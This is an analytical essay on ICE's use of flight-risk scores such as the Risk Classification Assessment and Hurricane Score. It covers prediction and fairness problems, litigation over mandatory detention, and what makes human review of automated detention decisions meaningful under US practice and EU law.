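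This is a problem for predicting absconding from facts about a person. A model fitted to cases from before 2025 would probably have greatly overestimated court attendance in Dallas in November. The people may have been just as reliable as before, but the government had made it riskier to come to court.

### Nobody sees what detained people would have done

Even in calmer years, developers lack evidence they need about the people ICE detains. ICE can find out whether people appear after it releases them, but nobody learns what detained people would have done if released, so the model has no label for their cases.

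Leaving detained people out of the data can distort the model. Suppose two men have identical files, but one comes to the interview with his pastor, who promises to drive him to court. The officer releases him and detains the other. The first man appears in court, which lowers the model's risk estimate for everyone with the same file, because the data do not include the pastor. If this happens often, the model will underestimate the risk from people whom officers detain. If officers detain people for reasons unrelated to risk, the distortion may be small, but the data alone cannot show which is the case.

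The problem gets worse as an agency releases fewer people. ICE's New York office has released so few people in recent years that a model would have hardly any outcomes to learn from, and those few people were probably unusual.

The labels for released people are unreliable as well. GAO interviewed 30 officials, lawyers and others about why people miss hearings. They mentioned deliberate absence less often than practical problems or gaps in information, such as not understanding the notice, not having updated an address, or having no transport. The court in Charlotte, which serves both North and South Carolina, had the highest in absentia rate in the country, at 64%, and Honolulu had the lowest, at 10%. A model that used missed hearings as its label would count someone who had no transport to a court in another state as having absconded.

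Models of danger usually predict arrest or conviction, which depend on police work as well as on what people do. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more offences there, and a model will rate its residents as more dangerous. Using only convictions for serious violence reduces this problem, but leaves fewer cases to train on.

### The evidence from criminal courts

The best evidence that prediction can help comes from bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on defendants whom judges had released and compared its choices with the judges'.

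The researchers could not know what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they made use of differences between judges. Cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They used the model to select more people to jail from this group, until the total jailed matched that of the stricter judges. Then they checked whether the model's selections were better than the stricter judges' choices.

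In simulations, the model outperformed the judges. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

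This is a serious argument for scores, because officers without a score still make predictions, and may make them badly. Even if four in five flags are wrong, officers using a tool could detain fewer people by mistake than they do now. But the result comes from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the model's recommendations. The simulation also depends on having many released defendants and judges who differ in leniency, so ICE would find it hard to repeat in an office that releases hardly anyone.

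In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial program courts were already using to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, was no more accurate than a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. For defendants from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the formula about 67%. Dressel and Farid also recruited people online, most of whom presumably had no expertise in criminal justice, and showed them short descriptions of defendants. The average participant did slightly worse than COMPAS, but groups of participants deciding by majority vote were right about 67% of the time.

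Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, later found that the comparison had overstated how well people predict. Dressel and Farid's participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which real judges seldom do, and nearly half of the defendants reoffended. When reoffending was rarer, algorithms did better than people. This does less to weaken Dressel and Farid's point about the simple formula, which is that the extra questions in a long questionnaire add little if two facts predict just as well.

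Both 2018 studies are old by the standards of AI. A current model could read a whole case file instead of a few columns of data, and it might well predict better. But it would still have no outcomes for detained people, and its labels would still not separate people who fled from people who missed a hearing because of bad notice. It also couldn't have predicted from old case files that ICE was about to start making arrests at courthouses.

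### Why two fairness tests conflict

A score can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. COMPAS set off a famous argument about this in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than comparable white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both were right, because they were using different tests of fairness:

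- Equal meaning: among the people the tool flags, the same share would abscond in each group.

- Equal errors: the tool wrongly flags the same share of people who would appear in each group, and misses the same share of absconders.

Suppose 40 of the 100 people in group A would abscond, and 20 of the 100 in group B would. Both tools in the table identify three-quarters of the absconders in each group.

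| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal meaning: people flagged | 50, of whom 30 would abscond (60%) | 25, of whom 15 would abscond (60%) |
| Equal meaning: wrongly flagged | 20 of the 60 who would appear (33%) | 10 of the 80 who would appear (12.5%) |
| Equal errors: people flagged | 45, of whom 30 would abscond (67%) | 35, of whom 15 would abscond (43%) |
| Equal errors: wrongly flagged | 15 of the 60 who would appear (25%) | 20 of the 80 who would appear (25%) |

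With the equal-meaning tool, people in group A who would have appeared are almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as their counterparts in group B. The equal-errors tool removes that difference but makes a flag much weaker evidence against someone in group B.

Better engineering cannot solve this problem. Let *p* be the share of a group who would abscond (the base rate), *t* the share of absconders the tool catches, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who would abscond is then *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too. The only useful exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly (*f* = 0).

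Base rates of missed hearings differ enormously between immigration courts. If the 70% tool had the same error rates in Honolulu and Charlotte, about 21% of the people it flagged in Honolulu would miss a hearing, compared with about 81% in Charlotte. An agency has to decide whether it matters more that error rates are equal or that flagged people are equally likely to miss a hearing in each city. It should also ask why the base rates differ, since better transport or clearer notices might narrow the gap.

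### ICE's Hurricane Score

In February 2019, ICE began using the Hurricane Score on people in its electronic monitoring program. According to the 2025 inventory entry for DHS's *Hurricane Score*, an officer or analyst reviewing a person's level of supervision entered information about that person into the model, which returned a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk.

DHS describes it as a "quasi-binomial" model, which is closely related to standard logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. ICE developed this one in-house and trained it on closed cases from the monitoring program. Its inputs included age and sex, as well as the violations, time in the program and travel documents mentioned earlier. DHS has not published the weights, the boundaries between the five grades, or any error rates.

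It is unclear what the score predicted. The inventory entry refers to absconding. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) reports that DHS's Eric Hysen, in a 2024 letter to Just Futures Law, described the risk that someone would fail to check in with ICE officers. Two months later, in *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) wrote of failing "to comply with the program". Someone may miss a check-in because of a broken phone, without absconding.

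Training on closed cases may also have made the model overestimate everyone's risk, a problem similar to the one with EOIR's no-show rate. People who abscond leave the program quickly, while people who comply can stay in it for years, so closed cases may include too many absconders. ICE would have had to correct for this to avoid overestimating risk. And because every training case came from someone ICE had released, the training data offered little evidence about people ICE had never released.

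DHS tested the score for bias, but late. In December 2024, almost six years after ICE started using the score, Hysen disclosed that a review had found insufficient testing for bias. His team and ICE then compared scores with actual absconding, and he reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin. He gave no figures and did not say which kind of accuracy he meant. The distinction matters because, if people from different countries absconded at different rates, a given score could not have indicated the same risk for every country and also had equal error rates. In *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an analysis written with the help of an AI model, Vota (2026) reported looking for a public validation study and finding none.

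People in the program could not appeal their score. DHS said in the entry that law, "operational limitations" or government-wide guidance ruled out appeals, but did not specify which. It also acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to supervision that was too strict or too lenient.

A wrong score may also have been hard to correct. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the immigration lawyer Camille Mackler (2026) reports that the model used a person's existing level of monitoring as an input, so closer supervision made a high score more likely, and a high score could then justify still closer supervision. If an officer put the student from the first section on a GPS tracker because the office had trackers in stock, her score could rise although she had done nothing. At the next review, that score would look like a reason to keep the tracker on.

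There is a reasonable case for including the level of monitoring in the model. Officers may put people on trackers because they know something worrying about them, which would make the level a useful predictor. But the model cannot distinguish those decisions from ones that depended on how many trackers were in stock. Mackler's is the only published account of this feedback loop, and the size of the effect is unknown.

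DHS had listed the Hurricane Score as retired by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

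## Should a risk score be allowed to justify detention?

Even a fairly good flight-risk score wrongly flags many people, but officers who decide without one may make more mistakes. People disagree about which method predicts better and about whether any such prediction is a fair reason to detain someone.

### The case for scores

ICE's score began as a reform. *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World* (Frankel, 2025) traces DHS's interest in predictive algorithms to 2009, when Dora Schriro reviewed immigration detention and recommended that ICE use risk assessment to decide whom to detain. According to *Rigged by Design*, an Inquest essay by a campaigner who works with Just Futures Law, ICE then paid IBM $7.6 million for Automated Threat Prioritization, software that became the technical basis of the RCA. Many policymakers and some advocates supported the tool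 because they expected it to limit detention to people ICE needed to hold.

The RCA hardly ever recommended release when it first went nationwide. DHS's internal watchdog called it "time consuming, resource intensive, and not effective" for deciding whom to release. Supporters of scores can fairly answer that this result reflects ICE's cut-offs more than scoring itself, since the bail reforms ICE copied did reduce the number of people in jail.

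Scores should also make decisions more consistent. Two people with the same record and the same family ties ought to get the same result, whichever officer decides their case, but in immigration they often don't. Frankel cites *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales et al., 2009), which showed that judges in the same office can decide similar asylum cases very differently.

But a formula makes decisions consistent only if officers use it. ICE did not complete an RCA for 43% of the people it detained in fiscal year 2022, or for 33% in 2023, according to DHS Inspector General figures cited in Abhilasha Khanal's *Detained by Design* (American Immigration Lawyers Association law journal, 2026). Consistent use also spreads any error in the formula. When ICE wrongly listed protection-order violations as a trigger for mandatory detention, the error applied in every field office at once.

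The best evidence that risk scores predict well is still the simulation of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on ICE's decisions.

The argument from record-keeping is stronger. According to Frankel, immigration judges rarely write down why they granted or refused bond, and they give little reasoning when they do. A score leaves a record that other people can check. Once DHS released the RCA's rules, Evans and Koulish could find the protection-order error. In the New York case, the plaintiffs could show that the office had almost stopped releasing people whom the government itself had rated low risk. Without those ratings, ICE could more easily have said that it was releasing fewer people because the people it was now arresting were more dangerous.

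However, outsiders had to sue to get the records, and showing that a no-release policy probably existed hardly changed how many people the New York office released.

Frankel, a law professor, also thinks immigration policy shows human judgment at its worst, with decisions that reflect stereotypes and political pressure. Software has no motives of its own. He argues that if it made the first decision in each case, politicians would find it harder to interfere and officials would have less room for cruelty or unconscious bias. On this view, a risk score could protect people from an order to detain everyone.

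ICE's history is a problem for this argument. Frankel acknowledges that officials overrode the tool or altered it to recommend detention more often. A score lets an administration that wants more detention edit one formula instead of persuading thousands of officers. Hausman found that releases roughly halved when ICE changed its formula in June 2017.

The argument might work if ICE did not control the formula. Congress could, for example, write the weights into law or require public notice and comment before any change. Frankel does call for guardrails, and limiting ICE's control over the formula is the one that matters most for his argument about political interference.

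### The case against scores

The most basic objection is that detention based on a score locks people up for what others did. Suppose that 30% of released people with no stable address and no local family missed a hearing. A man who fits that description may be certain to attend, but he gets the same score as the others. ICE has never shown that it based the RCA's points on anyone's past behaviour, so they may not reflect even what others did.

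Defenders of risk scores can reply that every prediction generalises from other people. An officer who thinks that men without family here tend to run is doing the same, but from fewer cases and a less reliable memory. If it is wrong to detain someone on a generalisation, most detention for flight risk is wrong, with or without software.

Individual assessment can mean considering all the facts about a person, including ones that no form covers, such as a pastor's promise to drive them to court. It can also mean having evidence about the person's own intentions, such as an earlier escape. An officer who uses a score can still meet the first standard. Hardly any score meets the second, but many decisions officers make without a score would fail it too.

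A second objection is that the cut-off between risk levels is a policy choice that looks like a measurement. Evans and Koulish conclude that the RCA "supplied a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment". When ICE lowered its public safety cut-offs in January 2014, some people moved from low to medium risk although nothing about them had changed. A supervisor who saw "medium" could easily have taken it for a finding about the person.

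Officers who don't use a score still apply mental cut-offs, which nobody can inspect. ICE has not published its score's cut-off or an estimate of how many people would be wrongly detained under it. Publishing both would answer much of this objection.

The inputs can also carry old enforcement habits into new decisions. Inquest gives the example of gang databases, in which police list people partly for their tattoos, the colours they wear, their friends and where they live. The people listed are overwhelmingly young, and Black or Latino. The 2015 RCA rated suspected gang members a high public safety risk on that ground alone, so a man police had listed because of his cousins could get the same rating as someone with a serious criminal record.

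One good reason to prefer a well-designed score to an officer's impression is that a designer can delete the gang question, while an officer cannot forget a database entry after reading it. But an officer who reads the file sees where the allegation came from. RCA supervisors saw only the risk level unless they chose to open the answers behind it.

Khanal argues that asylum seekers and people who fear torture need special protection from risk scores. Detention makes it harder for them to find a lawyer and collect evidence, and it may make a judge think worse of them. So someone wrongly scored as high risk can lose their case as well as their freedom, and may then be sent back to persecution.

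This is a strong reason to treat wrongful detention as a very serious error when choosing a cut-off. It is harder to turn into a separate rule for asylum cases, because ICE often makes the custody decision before anyone has heard the claim. The student from the first section might not raise asylum until weeks after her arrest.

Khanal also notes that ICE released only 3% of the people whom the RCA recommended detaining in fiscal year 2023, and she treats this as blind reliance on the tool. The figure is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because the law presumably required ICE to detain some of those people, and officers may have reviewed other cases carefully and agreed with the recommendation.

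Critics say that scores make detention easier to expand. A quick, standard score lets ICE process more people with the same staff, a benefit that supporters advertise. Inquest adds that a scientific-looking number makes mass detention seem reasonable, and that the companies running detention centres profit when more people are rated risky.

The early years of the RCA support this argument somewhat, but the years since 2025 support it less. The largest recent expansion of detention without bond has come from a new interpretation of an old law, which applies regardless of a person's risk score.

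### Four positions

People who worry about risk scores want different rules. The table lists four possible rules and who comes closest to supporting each.

| Rule | Closest supporters | What a low score does | What a high score does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban scores | Inquest; Khanal for asylum and similar cases | Nothing | Nothing |
| Use scores only to support release | Some early supporters of the RCA | Counts towards release | Nothing |
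| Use scores as one factor, with reasons and a hearing | The New York plaintiffs, roughly | Counts towards release | Counts towards detention, but the person can contest it |
| Rely on scores more | Frankel, for immigration decisions in general | Release, unless someone intervenes | Detention, unless someone intervenes |

The Inquest essay argues for abolishing immigration detention, and so rejects better scoring as a remedy. On this view, any score divides immigrants into "safe" and "dangerous", and a more accurate one would only make locking up the second group look more acceptable. The essay describes electronic monitoring as an extension of incarceration, so releasing more people onto ankle monitors would not resolve its objection either.

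As long as ICE detains people, someone has to choose whom, and a better way of choosing could free some detainees now. Abolitionists can point out that reformers made much the same argument in 2009, and that ICE then rewrote their tool until it stopped recommending release. Reformers and abolitionists disagree largely about whether outsiders can stop an agency from doing that again.

The release-only rule deserves more attention. It is close to what the early reformers hoped for, but nobody in this debate seems to have worked it out in detail. In the earlier made-up example, the tool flagged 340 of 1,000 people. Under a release-only rule, ICE would release the other 660, of whom 30 would abscond. Officers would decide the 340 flagged cases without seeing the score. Someone wrongly flagged would still lose the chance of automatic release, but ICE could not use the flag as evidence against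 them.

This could fail in two ways. Officers would soon realise that anyone whose case reached them had not qualified for release, and might count that against the person. Giving officers some unscored cases as well would make this harder to infer. ICE could also set the cut-off so that almost nobody qualified, as it did with the first RCA. Somebody outside the agency would therefore need to set it.

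The third rule is the closest to ordinary legal practice. A judge or officer would treat the score like any other evidence, explain how much it counted, and let the person respond to it. The New York plaintiffs asked for individual assessments like those the office made before June 2017, when the RCA was one input among several. But they did not propose a general rule about scores, and the old process did not give detained people a copy of the result.

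This rule works only if the hearing is a genuine review of the case. If the judge has ten minutes and the only number in the file is a risk score of 5 out of 5, the score may decide the case even though it is officially only one factor.

Under the fourth rule, the score would set the default. That could help people with low scores in an office that releases almost nobody, if the office had to follow it. It would be worst for people wrongly scored as high risk, because each would have to persuade someone to depart from the recommendation.

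### Detention with no assessment at all

All four rules are written for cases in which someone assesses risk, but under the mandatory detention policy the Trump administration adopted in July 2025, ICE often does not have to assess it.

The policy rests on a 1996 law that requires the government to detain an immigrant who is "seeking admission" and is not clearly entitled to enter. Earlier administrations, including the first Trump administration, applied the law to people who had recently crossed the border or were entering the country, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). The government now applies it to people who crossed illegally at any time, even decades ago. They cannot ask an immigration judge for bond, so they have no chance to argue that they are neither dangerous nor likely to flee.

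The policy should not cover the student, because an officer admitted her on a visa. If she had crossed the border on foot, ICE could hold her without considering her address, her family or her record.

The government's reading has some logic. The law says "shall be detained" and sets no time limit, and it would be odd to give someone who avoided border inspectors a better chance of release than someone who went to them. The main reply is that if Congress had meant to require detaining millions of people already living in the country, it would have said so more clearly.

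Most judges have accepted that reply. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that more than 500 federal judges ruled against the government in some 20,000 cases over about a year. Nine of the eleven federal appeals courts that have ruled on the policy also rejected it, while the Fifth and Eighth Circuits accepted it. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where ICE holds thousands of immigrants. Two people with the same history can therefore have different rights depending on where ICE holds them.

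The Supreme Court will settle the question in the case of Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered the country without documents in 2005. He applied for asylum in 2016 and got a work permit. ICE arrested him in 2025 and held him without bond. A federal judge ruled that he was entitled to a bond hearing and later found him eligible for release.

In April 2026 the Second Circuit agreed that the law did not require his detention. Judge Joseph Bianco wrote for a unanimous panel that the government's reading would send a "seismic shock" through the detention system and society, Roll Call reported. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in July, and the Court agreed on 1 October, according to its docket. The case is not on the Court's *October Term 2026* calendar for the session that starts on 11 January 2027. A ruling is likely by early July 2027, since the Court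 usually finishes a term's cases by then.

The Court has also agreed to hear a separate case about people whom ICE detains because of criminal convictions or alleged links to terrorism. It will decide whether they are entitled to a bond hearing once their detention becomes "unreasonably prolonged", according to Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*. A win for the detainees would make flight risk and danger relevant again in cases where the law now mostly excludes those questions.

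### Would banning scores reduce detention?

A ban on scores would not have helped Barbosa da Cunha, because ICE detained him because of how he entered the country. The RCA once gave credit for a work permit, so a score might even have helped him if the law had allowed anyone to consider it.

Many critics of risk scores also oppose mandatory detention, so they are not being inconsistent. Inquest complains that ICE has pushed for the broadest reading of the mandatory categories under several administrations. But a government could still ban risk scores, take credit for the reform, and go on detaining the same people.

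A ban could affect detention decisions where officers still have a choice. The 2017 change shows that software can influence those decisions, and as far as is known the RCA has not recommended release since then. Removing the RCA would therefore remove a source of pressure to detain. But a ban written in general terms would also rule out a better tool that did recommend release, so in the long run it could either reduce or increase detention.

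Barring the use of risk scores to justify detention would probably have little immediate effect. ICE detained many thousands of people in 2022 and 2023 without completing an assessment, so it does not need a score to detain someone. Its New York office kept detaining nearly everyone even after the 2022 settlement. Officers who expect to get in trouble for releasing someone can refuse release without any software.

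A right to an individual hearing would protect more people, because it would cover those in mandatory detention as well as those with high scores. But that right would also need to be enforced. A Washington Post investigation found that ICE had violated several dozen court orders to release people or give them a bond hearing (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court to scrutinize ICE's mandatory detention policy for immigrants nationwide*). The executive branch can also fire the judges who hold these hearings, as Villagran notes.

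### What the alternatives cost and achieve

Detention for flight risk is much harder to justify if a milder measure would get people to court. In 2024 ICE said its electronic monitoring program cost under $4.20 per person per day, compared with about $152 for detention.

The saving per case is smaller than that, because cases take much longer when the person is free. Suppose a detained man's case takes 60 days and a monitored man's takes three years. Detention would cost about $9,100 and monitoring about $4,600. If the detained man's case took 30 days, the two would cost nearly the same. These figures leave out the detained man's lost wages and the effect on his family, which would favour monitoring. They also leave out the cost of finding people who abscond, which would favour detention.

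GAO reported in 2014 that more than 99% of the program's contractor-supervised participants came to their scheduled hearings while enrolled, and about 95% came to their final hearing. These figures somewhat overstate the program's success, because ICE chose who took part and the figures exclude anyone who had already absconded and left the program. They also predate the courthouse arrests of 2025.

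It is also unclear how much of the attendance was due to monitoring. Eagly and Shafer found that most people outside detention attended all their hearings, and most of those people would have come without an ankle monitor. A reminder call or a lawyer might have been enough for them. Monitoring can also grow without replacing detention. According to Inquest, ICE was monitoring close to 132,000 people under President Biden while it was detaining about 22,000.

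DHS now promotes leaving the country as a different way out of detention. A spokesperson told The Marshall Project that "being in detention is a choice". Villagran reported that in July 2026 the department was offering $2,600 and a free flight to people who deported themselves. At ICE's 2024 prices, $2,600 would pay for about 17 days of detention. The offer may suit someone with no case, but a person with a good asylum claim would have to give up that claim to get out.

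## What makes human review meaningful?

Meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the authority, information, time and independence to reach a different result from the one a risk score suggests. Otherwise, the score cannot be just one factor among several. DHS often responds to criticism of its tools by pointing out that an officer looks at the output, but that alone does not make the review meaningful.

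The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, prefers a definition based on results. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight is meaningful if it improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. That is the right goal, but since an agency can't know in advance whether a review will improve anything, it can instead check that the reviewer has the file and enough time to read it.

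### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the authority to override a system's output, in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which got different levels of help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes, according to the EDPS. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, adds that a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check their corrections and require them to explain their decisions.

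Reviewers also need the underlying file. An empty address field may mean that a woman has no home, or that the authorities are keeping her address secret to protect her. If an ICE officer had left the field blank for a woman in a domestic violence shelter, the first version of the RCA might have given her two flight risk points for having no stable address. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a decision may still count as fully automated if reviewers cannot look beyond the algorithm's data.

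Reviewers need to know how a tool fails before they can judge how much weight its output deserves. The Dutch guide suggests asking reviewers which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, and how often the tool is wrong. For a flight-risk score, reviewers should at least know what share of flagged people would have come to their hearings. ICE seems never to have measured this for the RCA.

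Meaningful review takes time. A reviewer with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, even without breaks. Suppose a proper review takes 45 minutes: 10 to read the file, 15 to talk to the person through an interpreter, 10 to check what they say, and 10 to decide and write down why. At that rate, one reviewer can finish ten files a day, so 60 files would require six reviewers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. It doesn't specify that maximum, and the right one depends on the decision.

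Reviewers should be independent of whoever sets the agency's targets. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices when the two differed. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice. But according to the EDPS, management cared more about the number of notices than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper check. An ICE supervisor under pressure to keep detention numbers up would be in a similar position.

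Written reasons give an appeal judge something to check. A reason needs to be specific enough for the person to show that it is false, such as "no address since March" rather than "flight risk". To do that, the person has to know which facts officials are relying on and have a way to answer, in a language they speak. The answer may be ordinary, as in one of the Dutch guide's examples, where an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

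### The legal tests in Europe

European law treats real and token human review differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them, as a detention decision clearly does, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but it applies even if nobody invokes it. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated it as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Only legal authorisation is realistic for detention. The authorising law must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and challenge the decision.

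Human review has two roles under Article 22. The ban on fully automated decisions does not apply if someone takes a real part in the decision before it is made. When a law permits a fully automated decision, the person affected can ask for a human to review it afterwards.

An agency cannot avoid the ban by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. In joint guidelines quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, European regulators say that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must be competent and consider all the relevant data.

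The *SCHUFA* case concerned a score that one organisation produced and another acted on. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the inputs and weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

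The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The Court of Justice of the EU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the credit agency's client "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

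This reasoning could extend to detention. If a European interior ministry calculated flight-risk scores and border police detained almost everyone with a high score, the score itself might count as the decision, even if an officer signed every order. The ministry would then need a law that authorised the scoring and contained the safeguards.

But *SCHUFA* does not settle the question. The Court relied partly on the gap in protection when the scorer and the decision-maker are separate. An agency that both calculates and applies a score, as ICE did with the RCA, has less excuse for being unable to explain it. The Court also did not say how often officials must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. The GDPR does not govern ICE's custody decisions, but if it did, it would be harder for ICE to argue that its officers did not draw strongly on the RCA, because they almost never overrode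 a recommendation to detain.

The EDPS takes a similar view in practice, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It wants organisations to treat a tool as if it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One EDPS example is HART, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the grade.

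A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police and other authorities process data to deal with crime. Its Article 11(1) also covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Dutch guide uses the same test of meaningful intervention for the directive and the GDPR. Immigration detention is usually an administrative matter, so the GDPR is more likely to apply. Under the Dutch approach, an agency would gain little by describing its score as a policing tool.

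Article 22 may change, but the existing version still applies. The European Commission wants to move away from the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. A draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the Council was heading into negotiations on the wider package.

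### The same case, signed off and reviewed

Suppose ICE arrests the student from the first section and uses the first version of the RCA. Her visa record lists a dormitory she has left, so the officer enters "no stable address" (+2). The officer also enters "no family or community support" (+2), because the file mentions none. Nothing else counts for or against her. Her flight risk score is +4, which is high, and her public safety score is 0. The program recommends detention with the option of bond and suggests $4,000.

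In the sign-off version, a supervisor with 60 files to review reads only the summary screen of a detained woman's file and agrees after two minutes. He has full authority to release her, but he makes the decision without anyone having asked her where she lives.

In the real review, the supervisor has 45 minutes and questions the student. She says she has been living in her aunt's flat for eight months. He phones the aunt, who confirms it and sends a photo of a letter addressed to the student there. This removes both warning signs, and living at one address for more than six months takes a point off her score. The score is now −1, which is medium, so the program makes no recommendation and he has to decide himself. The aunt offers to drive her to court. He releases her with monthly check-ins and writes down the address, the aunt's offer and the two errors in the form.

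The supervisor in the real review could also reasonably have kept the student in custody if the aunt had said that the student was planning to disappear before her hearing. A review can be good even when the reviewer agrees with the program, as long as the reviewer could have found out if the program was wrong.

### Before the decision, on appeal, and by audit

The supervisor caught the mistake before the student lost more than a few hours. An appeal could have caught it later, and an audit might have shown that officers often leave addresses out.

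| Kind of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Wrong or missing facts about one person | Errors that look normal in a single file |
| Appeal afterwards | Mistakes of fact or law that the person can point to | Mistakes about people who never appeal |
| Audit of the whole system | Faulty rules, uneven error rates, reviewers who always agree | Individual mistakes, until the harm is done |

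ICE's error about protection orders shows why an agency needs audits as well as careful reviewers. The mistake was in the rule, so a supervisor could have checked every fact in a file and still missed it.

Audits can also examine the reviewers. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases. This high rate is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove the police were careless, because the program may have been right most of the time.

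Agencies with many cases often audit only a sample. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example and calls for the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If an agency reviewed only 10% of its detention decisions, nine in ten detainees would get no review.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that the main check should come before an agency adopts a tool. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and argues that they give governments a false sense of security and let them shift the blame for a bad tool onto frontline staff. He would require the agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Under such a rule, ICE would have had to explain in 2012 why its tool scored drunk driving the same as homicide.

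Green's proposal would catch bad design better than anyone reviewing individual files could. But it would not have revealed the aunt's flat, so the student would still have needed someone to look at her case.

### Supervisor, immigration judge or federal court?

An ICE supervisor is the quickest reviewer because he can phone the aunt and release the student the same day. But he answers to the people who set ICE's priorities.

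An immigration judge can question the student in person and set a bond. The judge does not answer to ICE, though the executive branch can fire immigration judges. The student has to ask for the hearing and may have to gather evidence while detained. Judges did not get the RCA's result, so they could weigh the evidence without a score in mind, but nobody at the hearing could spot an error in it.

A federal court is the most independent of the three, but it can do the least about an ordinary misjudgment because it mainly decides whether the detention is lawful. If ICE had the power to hold the student and gave her the hearing the law requires, the court probably would not free her over a blank address field alone.

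Federal courts are better placed to address patterns that no single file would have revealed, such as the jump in detentions in New York. Enforcing a ruling is harder, as the New York case also showed.

Reviewers can also be less careful when they know others will review the case later. A supervisor who expects a judge to correct his mistakes has less reason to call and check the facts. But the judge never sees the case of a detainee who gives up and accepts deportation before the bond hearing.

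### Design choices

The order in which reviewers see information matters because people tend to cling to what they learn first, a habit called anchoring. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests having reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing the two. In a custody case, the supervisor would read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then explain any change. This takes longer, but it produces evidence of how the score affects decisions. If supervisors switch from "release" to "detain" whenever the score is high, and can rarely name a fact they had missed, they are probably deferring to the score.

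Reviewers should have to do the same paperwork whether they agree or disagree with an output. The RCA required a written reason only for an override, so agreeing was always less work. The EDPS mentions that operators might have to explain why they reject an output, which would create the same imbalance unless they also had to explain why they accept one. Even with equal paperwork, busy reviewers will paste in a stock sentence, but asking them to name one fact that is not in the score would make this harder.

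A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review decisions with legal effects, independently of each other. ICE already had an officer and a supervisor on each case, but the supervisor could see the recommendation and whether the officer agreed with it. Two people working separately would be a stronger check but would double the work. At 45 minutes per review, 60 files would take more than 11 working days instead of between five and six.

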